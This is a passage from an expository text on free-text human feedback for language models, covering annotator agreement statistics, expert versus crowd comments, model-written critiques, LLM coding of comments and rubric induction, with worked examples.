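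Commenting on a random sample of outputs is probably the best of these ways to cut costs when the goal is diagnosis. If a fault occurs in a share p of outputs and annotators always mention it, the chance that at least one of n comments mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A hundred comments take about five hours and have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 3% of outputs. For a fault that affects one output in 200, the chance is only 39%, and raising it to 95% would take about 600 comments, or 30 hours. Annotators miss some faults, so the real chances are lower. Developers can find faults faster by choosing outputs with low ratings, but then they can't tell how common the faults are overall, and they miss any that the raters overlooked.

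Collecting a sample of comments also takes only a small share of the time set aside for comparisons. At the speeds that Scheurer and colleagues measured, annotators can make 5,000 comparisons and write 288 comments in 100 hours. That is 15% fewer comparisons than they could make if they wrote no comments, and 288 comments are enough to find most of the common faults. Training may need many more comments than that. Comments that users volunteer take no annotator time.

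## Do different people's comments agree?

People who comment on the same output often write different things, and the comments alone don't show whether the writers disagree. When annotators rate or rank outputs, they all answer the same question and pick from the same answers. Annotators who comment in their own words choose which question to answer as well as how to answer it, so their comments are harder to compare. Even so, people's ratings and rankings agree less than the standardised format suggests.

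### Why comments differ

Two comments on one output can differ because the writers disagree, because they noticed different things, or because they worded the same point differently. Suppose one annotator writes "Misses the ethical concerns" about the summary "AI can change industries", and three others write these comments:

| Comment | Possible reason for the difference |
|---|---|
| "Only gives one side of the argument" | Same point, different words |
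| "Doesn't say which industries" | Attention to a different omission |
| "Short and gets the main point" | Disagreement about whether the ethics matter |

Each of these reasons is a guess. The annotator who liked the summary may not have noticed that it left out the ethical concerns, and might call them essential if someone pointed them out. The one who asked about industries may have noticed the omission and thought it less important. A rating scale for coverage would have made all four annotators judge the same thing.

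Agreement is also hard to measure by counting comments, because annotators may not mention every fault they see. If 40 of 100 annotators mention a fault, the other 60 may have missed it, thought it too minor to mention, or not considered it a fault. Annotators asked for only the most important fault may also leave out others they consider serious. Suppose a summary has two equally serious faults, and every annotator sees both and picks one at random to write about. Two annotators will then name the same fault only half the time, even though they agree completely about the summary.

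Researchers have studied such differences in natural language inference, a task in which people read a passage and decide whether a statement about it is true, false or could be either. The dataset LiveNLI contains 122 items, each with answers and written explanations from at least ten crowd workers. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that workers who gave different answers had often judged different claims within the statement. In 16 items, about 13%, workers gave the same answer for very different reasons. Asking annotators to highlight the relevant words may not reveal these differences. *LiTEx* (2025), which introduced a scheme for classifying such explanations, found that people can highlight the same words and still explain their answers differently.

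### Measuring agreement

Someone has to code the comments before measuring how well they agree. Suppose two readers sort the same 200 comments into "coverage" and "other". Each reader puts 154 (77%) under "coverage", and the two readers agree on 170 (85%).

| | Reader 2: coverage | Reader 2: other |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: coverage | 139 | 15 |
| Reader 1: other | 15 | 31 |

Two readers who assigned these categories at random, in the same proportions, would agree on

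0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 0.646

of the comments, so Cohen's kappa is

(0.85 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.58.

That is much less impressive than 85% agreement. Someone who put every comment under coverage without reading any would agree with either reader 77% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

This kappa measures how consistently two readers interpret comments, not whether two writers have the same view of an output. To measure that, researchers must compare the categories of at least two people's comments on each output. The result depends on how broad the categories are. "Misses the ethical concerns" and "Doesn't say which industries" both count as coverage, so two annotators with different complaints would appear to agree. Narrower categories would separate these complaints but are harder to apply consistently.

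Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, measured both kinds of agreement on explanations from LiveNLI and a similar dataset called VariErr. They used eight categories of reasoning, such as pointing out that the passage doesn't mention something or drawing on background knowledge. Two trained students coded 100 explanations from each dataset and reached a kappa of 0.83 on LiveNLI and 0.79 on VariErr. The readers therefore agreed well. The writers agreed less, as the share of explanation pairs in the same category shows:

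| How four annotators answered | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three against one | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Three different answers | 50% | 54% |

When all four annotators gave the same answer, 24% to 38% of explanation pairs used different kinds of reasoning. When they gave three different answers, about half the pairs used the same kind. For example, two annotators both wrote that a passage didn't say whether an author's hunches were realistic, but one concluded that the statement could be true or false and the other that it was false. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and the annotators were explaining their own answers, not criticising a model's. Still, the results suggest that we can't reliably infer a person's reason from their verdict, or their verdict from their reason.

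Annotators also had persistent habits. On the items they shared, one LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. If one group comments on model A and another on model B, a developer could therefore mistake a difference between the groups for a difference between the models.

### Comments from researchers and from crowd workers

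Comparing two experiments on summaries is one way to test whether it matters how many people write the comments. In one, from 2022, Scheurer and colleagues wrote all 100 comments themselves. A language model produced 20 refinements of each summary. A second model turned the comment and the refinements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers kept the refinement whose embedding was closest to the comment's. People preferred this refinement to the original summary 67.0% of the time.

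The method did no better than chance in 2023, when Scheurer and colleagues used comments from many crowd workers. The refinement closest to the comment beat a randomly chosen one in 48.3% of comparisons, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The researchers believe this is because the crowd workers' comments were much more diverse than their own.

The method assumes that a comment describes what the improved text should contain. "Mention that AI raises ethical concerns" resembles a good refinement, but "Too one-sided", a request for the same change, has almost nothing in common with the refined text. A small team writing its own comments can easily settle into one style, but a large group without a common format probably won't.

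That explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. The 67.0% is a comparison with the original summary and the 48.3% with another refinement, so the gap between them overstates the change. The later experiment also had only five refinements to choose from, which left less to gain from choosing well. The crowd workers' comments were still usable. When the researchers asked a language model which refinement best incorporated the comment, its choices beat random ones 56.0% of the time. Picking the longest refinement without looking at the comment won 65.0% of the time, probably because most of the comments were complaints that something was missing. So the experiment is better evidence against measuring textual similarity than against collecting comments from many people.

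### Ratings and rankings are inconsistent too

Standard answers remove differences in wording, but they don't make people consistent. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same responses or call them equal. The researchers then checked whether the ratings implied the same result as the choice. In 500 comparisons by people, they found:

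| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Treating the two formats as two annotators gives a kappa of only about 0.11, but most of the disagreement comes from ties. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

Much of the inconsistency could also come from ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Comparing the ratings with the rankings in the same way gives 63%, so changing the format produced about as much inconsistency as changing the annotator.

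The feedback format can still affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that each generated 64 answers and used a reward model to pick one. One reward model had learned from ratings and the other from rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. When people ranked the answers, the rankings-based system improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-based system by 5.3. When people rated the answers, the rankings-based system gained 4.3 points and the ratings-based system 5.0.

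Only written explanations showed why rankings and ratings conflicted. For one pair of responses, the annotators who ranked them preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The annotators who rated them marked the denser one down for its density and for failing to follow the instructions.

Ratings also vary from person to person. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between outputs rather than differences between raters or random error. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017), three crowd workers scored each of 2,460 computer-generated sentences about hotels and restaurants on six-point scales. The ICC was 0.45, which is usually considered moderate.

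That result is old and comes from systems that wrote much simpler text than current models do, but newer results are mixed at best. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emotional text from eight systems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers to mental health questions. Four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) judged how models responded over many days to a user's growing delusions.

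| Study | Raters per output | ICC for a single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Novikova and colleagues | 3 crowd workers | 0.45 |
| *Two Emojis of Difference* | 3 annotators | 0.12 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 0.27 |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | 4 raters | 0.51 to 0.82 |

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, so a large part of the variation came from how generously each person used the scale. The raters of the delusion conversations agreed much more closely, especially on what stage of recognition a model had reached (0.82), though less so on its interpretation (0.51). Low ICC values are hard to interpret because the ICC will be close to zero if the outputs are nearly identical in quality, even when raters give almost the same scores.

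Comparisons don't depend on how generously each person scores, which may be why they tend to be more consistent. When people judged aesthetic quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), each annotator's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's if it came from pairwise comparisons, and 0.71 to 0.87 if it came from scores. But comparisons can produce a winner even when there is hardly any difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges gave paired responses nearly equal scores on average, yet chose winners and often changed their choice when they repeated the comparison. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two human experts judging the same item disagreed about the winner 50.1% of the time.

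People don't even agree fully with themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They were more consistent when they had originally called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would agree with each other only about 68% of the time. The 70% agreement between annotators on summaries could therefore reflect very little real difference of opinion, although it comes from a different task. Comments presumably vary in the same way, since someone who rereads a summary three days later may notice a different fault.

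### Ranking people from comments alone

The best evidence that free text can support reliable rankings comes from medical education, where supervisors write comments about trainee doctors. In *The Hidden Value of Narrative Comments for Assessment*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and Eva (2017) used comments on two cohorts of first-year internal medicine trainees at the University of Toronto, with 46 to 48 in each. They divided the trainees into sets of 15 or 16 and recruited 24 specialists from outside the programme. Four specialists ranked each set using only the comments. The table gives the reliability of the rankings, where 1 would mean that differences between readers had no effect.

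| Comments | Readers | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year | 4 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Full year | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First three reports | 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| First three reports | 2 (projected) | 0.80 | 0.75 |

One reader is only moderately reliable, and the highest figures come from averaging. If a single reader has a reliability of G, the average of k readers has a reliability of

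kG / (1 + (k − 1)G).

With G at 0.60 and four readers, this gives 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86, close to the 0.85 that Ginsburg and colleagues report. In a follow-up, *Cracking the code*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues asked twelve second-year trainees to do the ranking, and the reliability for four readers was 0.84.

These figures measure agreement between readers of the same comments, not between the people who wrote them. If every supervisor had overlooked the same weakness in a trainee, the readers could have agreed perfectly on a wrong ranking. The study doesn't show whether comments from a different group of supervisors would have produced the same ranking.

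The readers also had advantages that someone reading comments about a language model may lack. *Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency* points out that supervisors often write in vague or idiosyncratic terms whose real meaning readers have to work out. Other doctors are used to doing this. The readers had several reports on each trainee, whereas an annotator usually writes one comment on one output. The nearest equivalent would be to rank language models using a large collection of comments on each.

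### When disagreement is information

Some comments disagree because an annotator made a mistake. If one annotator writes that a summary gives the wrong date and another writes that the date is right, you can check the source article to see who is correct. Other disagreements come from differences in taste or values. If one person wants a two-line answer and another wants examples, each comment accurately describes what its writer wants.

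The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues seem to have disagreed about values. They had trained together for 90 minutes and had a detailed description of every score, yet their ratings differed in a consistent direction. On the scale for whether a response made the model's limits clear, one strict psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

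In interviews, the more generous colleague said the first question was whether a response could hurt someone. The strict psychiatrist stressed cultural context, and the third cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist chose. More raters would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many of them held each view.

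The study has only three raters, and people can come up with a neat philosophy afterwards to explain their scores. It is also unclear what the strict psychiatrist's high scores for potential harm mean. Jafari and colleagues cite them as a sign of a coherent outlook, but they describe 5 as the best score on every scale in one place and as the most harmful in another. The consistent gap on the scale for limits is more convincing, because random error wouldn't produce it.

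People sometimes differ on a sensitive subject without having settled views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where the same person gave different scores to an identical response. The researchers classed 57% of them as non-attitudes, where the content gave people no real basis for a stable preference. Another 32% were constructed preferences, where people could reasonably judge the response in more than one way, and 9% were signs of confusion about the task. One person scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and then at 54. A comment might have shown whether that person first rewarded the answer's balance and then penalised its failure to take a position. For non-attitudes, asking for a comment could make matters worse, because someone with no real preference may invent a reason.

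Developers can separate some of these cases by showing annotators one another's comments and asking whether they accept them. VariErr uses a similar check, with four human judgements of whether each of its 1,933 explanations is valid (7,732 in total). If most annotators accept "Misses the ethical concerns", they had probably overlooked the fault or not bothered to mention it, whereas if they reject it, they disagree with the comment. Some people will accept a plausible criticism just because someone else has made it, so the check probably overstates agreement.

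Why people's comments disagree affects which ones a developer should keep. If an outlier reflects different values rather than a mistake, a rule that drops outliers, like HelpSteer3's, removes a minority opinion from the data.

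## What expertise do writing and interpreting comments take?

Writing comments takes expertise because annotators can't write about faults they don't notice. Experts notice far more than ordinary annotators do, although much of the difference may come from spending more time. Interpreting comments also takes expertise, because only someone who knows the subject can tell whether an outlying comment is a mistake or the one sharp observation in the set. Language models can now do most of the sorting of comments, but someone who knows the subject still has to check the result.

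### What experts notice

Machine translation allows a good comparison because several groups have checked the same translations for errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators check 497 passages that seven systems and one human translator had translated from English into Russian. In-house evaluators checked the same translations. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or experience in translation. The researchers also had error annotations from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

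| Annotators | Median minutes per translation | Errors found per translation | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The professionals found seven times as many errors as the WMT annotators, but expertise probably explains only part of the difference. The in-house evaluators worked in almost the same way as the WMT annotators but spent more than four times as long on each translation, and they found five times as many errors. The professionals found 1.4 times as many errors as the in-house evaluators, but almost all the additional errors were minor, and the two groups found nearly the same number of major ones. The professionals also earned twice the in-house evaluators' hourly wage and took 2.6 times as long, so each translation cost about five times as much to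 check.

The two groups marked similar numbers of errors, but often not the same ones. The in-house evaluators marked only 52% of the errors that the professionals marked, and the professionals marked 65% of those that the in-house evaluators marked. Each group either missed many errors or marked things that the other wouldn't call errors. It's unclear from the study which, because nobody has a list of the true errors, and Popov and colleagues concede that they couldn't measure the quality of the annotations directly. They report that the professionals caught 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators marked, but that figure is too high because a translation counts as 100% covered if the WMT annotators found no errors in it.

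The professionals marked and categorized errors instead of writing comments, so the study shows what experts notice but not what they would choose to comment on. Almost two thirds of the errors they marked concerned grammar, style and other matters of form. A separate score for fluency may have encouraged them to look for such errors.

The format of feedback affects how much of an expert's knowledge it captures. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), crowd workers' ratings of translations correlated poorly with the errors that professional translators marked, and the two methods ranked the systems quite differently. Professionals' judgements showed a large gap between human and machine translations when they marked errors, but not when they used simpler evaluation methods. A developer who pays for an expert and asks only for a rating may therefore waste much of the money.

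Crowd workers also tend to be more lenient than experts. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did and corrected very little. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations between a person with a problem and someone offering support. Three experts and a varying number of crowd workers answered the same 21 questions about the conversations, such as how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

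The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement. The median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowd workers. Some annotators also explained their ratings, which shows what the crowd workers missed. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everybody goes through. Only one of four crowd workers called it dismissive. Of the other three, one thought it validated the person's emotions, another that it encouraged them to say more, and the third that it showed understanding.

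In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No expert did. The 48% sounds worse than it is, because there were typically three crowd workers per conversation. If each of them made this mistake independently with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.48

gives a p of about 0.20, so roughly four in five did not.

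People wrote all the replies in this study, so it doesn't directly test judgements of a language model. On six of the nine scales in one dataset, crowd workers agreed better than experts with the people who had received the support (a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers and recipients both inflated their ratings to be nice. But recipients are the best authority on whether they felt understood. Experts are the right people to judge whether a reply follows good practice, but a less obvious choice to judge whether it was comforting.

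### Critiques written by a model

Annotators who lack expertise could read a model's critique of an output before they write their own. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

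Two years later, McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the idea to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their model, CriticGPT, learned through RLHF to point out problems in code. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred a model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than the paid reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much a current model would help.

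Invented faults are a bigger problem for novices than for experts. Suppose a model's critique lists four real faults and two invented ones. An expert can cross out the invented ones, but a novice who accepts all six gives the developer a list that is one third wrong. So annotators still need expertise when a model finds the faults for them, because they have to reject the false ones. Annotators may also stop looking for faults once they have read a critique, and their comments would then omit any that the model missed.

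Results from translation suggest that models miss many errors. Popov and colleagues tested GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4o to mark translation errors. It found 44% of the errors that professional translators marked, not far below the 52% that in-house evaluators found. These figures don't measure how many of the model's other marks were false alarms. Even so, some evaluation projects already give annotators a model's error marks as a starting point, and Popov and colleagues write that this has cut costs without lowering quality.

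A model can also miss the same things crowd workers miss. In the study of supportive conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, with a median kappa of 0.60. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than one person's rating. But its kappa was only 0.17 on whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. The model would therefore be little help to a crowd worker who had missed that kind of dismissal.

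### Reading between the lines

An expert's comment can still be hard to use, because experts often leave out what a colleague would understand anyway. The doctors who ranked trainees consistently from written comments were good at filling in these gaps. In an earlier study, *Reading between the lines* (2015), Ginsburg and colleagues had 24 faculty doctors sort first- and second-year trainees into categories using only comments from the trainees' supervisors, then interviewed the doctors about how they decided.

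The doctors scanned the comments for what they called flags and inferred what the supervisor had meant but not written. They considered how specific, numerous and consistent the comments were, and could give more weight to a remark about one kind of competence than another. They also took into account who the supervisor was and the type and timing of the trainee's placement. The doctors seemed to share a "hidden code". To give an invented example, "will do well with more experience" could be an encouragement or a warning, and a reader who knows how supervisors write would have a better chance of telling which.

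Politeness is one reason supervisors' comments need decoding. *Hedging to save face* (2016) found that supervisors' reports were full of hedges and other polite strategies, possibly because supervisors write them in a difficult social situation. Reports also serve several purposes at once, such as advising the trainee and recording a judgement for the training programme, and a sentence that works as tactful advice can be useless as a record.

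Readers don't have to be senior to understand the coded language in comments. When Ginsburg and colleagues gave the ranking task to second-year trainees, the trainees' rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of faculty, about as high as possible given the inconsistency between individual readers. The trainees were close to the people who write such comments and had received similar ones themselves. But inferring unstated meaning can also lead readers astray, since two people can guess differently.

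Annotators have less reason to be polite about a language model's work than about a colleague's, because they don't have to work with the model afterwards. It is harder for them to avoid relying on unstated standards. A lawyer who writes "No partner would sign this" about a model's draft contract may have three specific clauses in mind. Another lawyer could probably work out which ones, but a developer would have to ask.

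### Coding by hand

Researchers traditionally make comments countable by coding them with a codebook, which defines each category and when to use it. Someone usually starts by reading a sample of perhaps a hundred comments, drafting categories, and writing a definition, some examples and a rule for borderline cases for each. Two people then independently code the same comments and calculate their agreement, for example with Cohen's kappa. They discuss the comments they coded differently, rewrite the rules that led to the disagreements, and try again on new comments. When another round no longer helps, they code the rest.

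Rules for borderline comments take the most expertise to write. "Only gives one side of the argument" could count as a complaint about coverage, because something is missing, or about accuracy, because the summary misrepresents the article. A codebook can settle this by reserving "accuracy" for statements that the article contradicts. But whoever writes that rule has to know that the distinction matters to the developer, who might fix an omission and a false statement in different ways.

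Clearer rules can greatly improve agreement between coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 political texts for whether they dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of coders. Using a codebook based only on a published article's description, the three reached an alpha of about 0.27. After they added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases, alpha rose to 0.64. The true improvement is probably smaller, because they coded the same texts both times. They could remember some of their earlier decisions, and the new rules may have fitted those texts better than they would fit others.

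Hand coding works well for small collections. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts evaluated 50 pieces of health advice from a language model and left 79 remarks. About half concerned clarity, and another quarter concerned tone, with complaints that the advice was condescending, too direct or unsympathetic. The experts' ratings were positive on average, so the developers learned more about what to improve from the remarks than from the scores. One person can code 79 remarks in an afternoon. The roughly 245,000 comments in HelpSteer3 would take more than 2,000 hours to code at 30 seconds each, and twice that if two people coded each one.

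### Coding by a language model

A language model can apply the same codebook to every comment in a collection of that size. Nakamura and colleagues tested how well models do this on tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 language models decided whether each text belonged to a given category.

On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average agreement between people (alpha) was 0.61. Agreement between people and models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for 12 models, and was lower for one old, small model. On the other seven tasks, agreement fell to 0.28 between people and to 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same 12 models. These models therefore agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another.

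The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. The researchers compared each model with one person at a time, separating the texts on which the other two people agreed from those on which they disagreed. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched the held-out person 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. There were only two possible answers, so when the other two disagreed, the held-out person's answer was always the majority answer. The models therefore sided with the majority on divided texts 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

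Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, the person isn't necessarily right, because the text or the codebook may be ambiguous. The clearer codebook raised agreement between people and most of the recent models, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. But the human benchmark was fairly low, because the coders had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases. A trained team might well have outperformed the models.

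The researchers suggest having several models code the texts and sending those on which they disagree to a person. If some texts remain ambiguous, the final count can be a range. Let Yᵢ be 1 if comment i belongs to a category and 0 if it doesn't, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the comment is ambiguous. The true share θ of N comments in the category then lies between two limits:

(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ ≤ θ ≤ (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

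Suppose 600 of 1,000 comments clearly complain about an omission, 300 clearly don't, and 100 are ambiguous. Then between 60% and 70% of the comments complain about an omission. That range is precise enough for most decisions about what to fix in a model.

Political texts are in one respect easier to code than comments, because the coder mainly has to identify a topic, whereas coding a comment requires working out what it evaluates. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) examines evaluative language in TED talks. Twenty-four linguistics students and three language models decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation, and if so whether it was a feeling ("grateful"), a judgement of someone's behaviour ("unfair") or an assessment of a thing ("boring"). A senior researcher coded 440 of the sentences as a standard. The table shows the average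 alpha for each category.

| Coders compared | Feelings | Judgements of people | Assessments of things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the senior researcher | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| One model and the senior researcher | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did, but agreement was poor in every case. Imamovic and colleagues consider both the human and the model annotations too unreliable for training a classifier. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the second row includes their disagreements with each other. The students were also not native speakers of English, and some may have been tired or uninterested. Matching one senior researcher is a narrow test when several readings of a sentence are reasonable.

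The students often disagreed because they lost track of what the speaker was evaluating. One student classified "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of a thing and another as a judgement of people, perhaps because "weird" so often describes people. They also disagreed over long sentences. When a speaker said that biologists get furious with him because there is absolutely no evidence of life beyond Earth, each student coded a different half. Comments on a model's output raise the same difficulties. "Annoyingly vague, though I liked the examples" contains a feeling, a criticism and some praise, so a coder should split it before choosing categories.

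The models' mistakes were more systematic. They recognised 84% to 90% of the sentences that expressed feelings but only 16% to 22% of those that judged people, and they misclassified many of the judgements as feelings. A developer who relied on the totals would greatly overestimate how often people expressed feelings, and coding more sentences wouldn't correct the error. With three differently worded prompts, the same model scored 0.24, 0.43 and 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Additional training made the model better at recognising evaluative sentences, but its score for recognising feelings fell from 0.74 to 0.17.

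Results on actual feedback look better, but they come from a weaker test. In *LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback* (2026), a model sorted feedback about a tax service into categories, and five expert reviewers checked its choices. The difference between the model and the experts was not statistically significant, but a small test can easily miss a real difference, so this doesn't prove they are equally good. The reviewers also saw the model's category before giving their own opinion, which probably made them more likely to accept it.

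### Inducing a rubric

Coding shows which faults people mention, but a developer may also want to know what standards the experts are applying, so that a model can apply them to new outputs. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, have a language model infer those standards from comments that experts have attached to particular passages of a document. Their method has four steps:

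1. A model reads a set of comments and writes a first rubric. Each criterion states when to comment, what concern to raise and where the criterion stops applying, and gives examples.
2. A model receives a document, the passage that the expert commented on and the rubric. It predicts the expert's comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. An LLM judge compares the prediction with the real comment and gives it a score from 0 to 10. A high score requires the same concern at the same level of detail, without unrelated criticisms. The judge also explains the score.
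4. A model revises the rubric. It sees each prediction alongside the real comment, the judge's explanation and the criteria responsible, so it can add a missing criterion, narrow one that is too broad or merge two that overlap.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. Suppose the first rubric counts it as a flaw when a summary omits something important. For the summary "AI can change industries", the model might predict the comment "Doesn't say which industries", but the expert wrote "Misses the ethical concerns". The revised rubric could count it as a flaw when an article weighs a benefit against a risk and the summary mentions only the benefit.

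For each of nine tasks, the researchers ran ten rounds, picked the rubric that did best on a second set of documents, and tested it on a third set. Only two of the tasks, reviews of research proposals and of essays, used comments written by people. The table gives the average scores on those two, on the task with the largest gain, and overall.

| Task | No rubric | First rubric | Revised rubric |
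|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (human comments) | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays (human comments) | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Cybersecurity (synthetic comments) | 1.18 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The average gain of about 2 points comes mostly from the synthetic tasks, where a model had generated the comments from an existing rubric. Those comments had a rubric to rediscover, whereas a human reviewer may not follow one. The two tasks with human comments account for only 6% of the total gain, while cybersecurity alone accounts for about a third. Essays improved clearly, but the gain on research proposals is small enough to be due to chance, given how much the scores varied over five runs.

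Most of the gain also came from the first rubric, which added 1.76 points. Revising it added another 0.27 on average. A developer with little time could skip the revision loop and lose only about an eighth of the benefit.

In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the predictions and judged them. Yoshida and colleagues found a similar pattern when other models wrote the predictions, but Gemini was still the judge. They acknowledge that its scores need to be checked against human opinion. The method also starts from a passage the expert has already picked out, so the experiment didn't test knowing where to comment, which is a large part of expertise.

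A rubric is easier for people to read than a pile of comments. For research proposals, the first rubric had five criteria, including claims without citations and research questions that were too broad. The revised one had nine, including literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. It also had a criterion for things the reviewer praised, which the first lacked. One reviewer wrote all the comments, so the rubric describes that person's standards and habits, and another reviewer's could look quite different.

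The researchers also gave the rubrics to a model that was revising poor drafts. After three rounds without a rubric, the revisions satisfied an average of 3.41 more criteria of the original rubric than the drafts had. The average gain was 4.03 with the first induced rubric and 4.30 with the revised one. Using a rubric therefore added less than one criterion to the gain, and both the drafts and the comments were synthetic.

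### What is left for the expert reader

Interpreting comments still takes an expert reader, but language models have moved most of the work from coding comments to checking codes and rubrics. At 30 seconds each, an expert can check 200 randomly chosen comments in less than two hours. If the expert and the model disagree on 20 of them, the disagreement rate for the whole collection is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. The expert should code the sample without seeing the model's answers, to avoid being swayed by them.

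The sample also has to be random. Comments on which several models disagree are the best place to look for unclear rules, but models miscode them more often than other comments, so checking only these would make the coding look worse than it is. It would also miss any mistake that all the models make. If every model reads a lawyer's dry understatement as praise, the models will agree, and only a person who knows how lawyers write will notice the error.

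Rubrics are harder to check than codes. An expert can read nine criteria in a few minutes and cross out a bad one, but noticing that a tenth is missing is much harder. The comments that the rubric predicts worst are a good place to look for missing criteria, and there would be plenty of them on research proposals, where the average score was only 3.42 out of 10. Experts should also read some new outputs, because practitioners in the EvalGen study kept discovering criteria as they graded, and an expert who saw only the rubric might approve an incomplete list.

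## Can comments show which model is better?

Comments can show how two models differ, but they can't establish which is better until someone turns them into numbers. Counting complaints is the obvious way to do that, but it can rank two models wrongly even when every complaint is accurate.

### From single judgements to a ranking

Developers combine ratings by averaging them. Suppose two models each answer 500 questions, and each model's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each average then has a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045 points, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.063 points. A gap of more than about 0.12 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

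An average score also depends on how generous the raters are. The organisers of the WMT translation conference adjust for this by rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context*, one English-to-German system in the 2020 evaluation came fifth of ten on raw averages and eighth after the adjustment.

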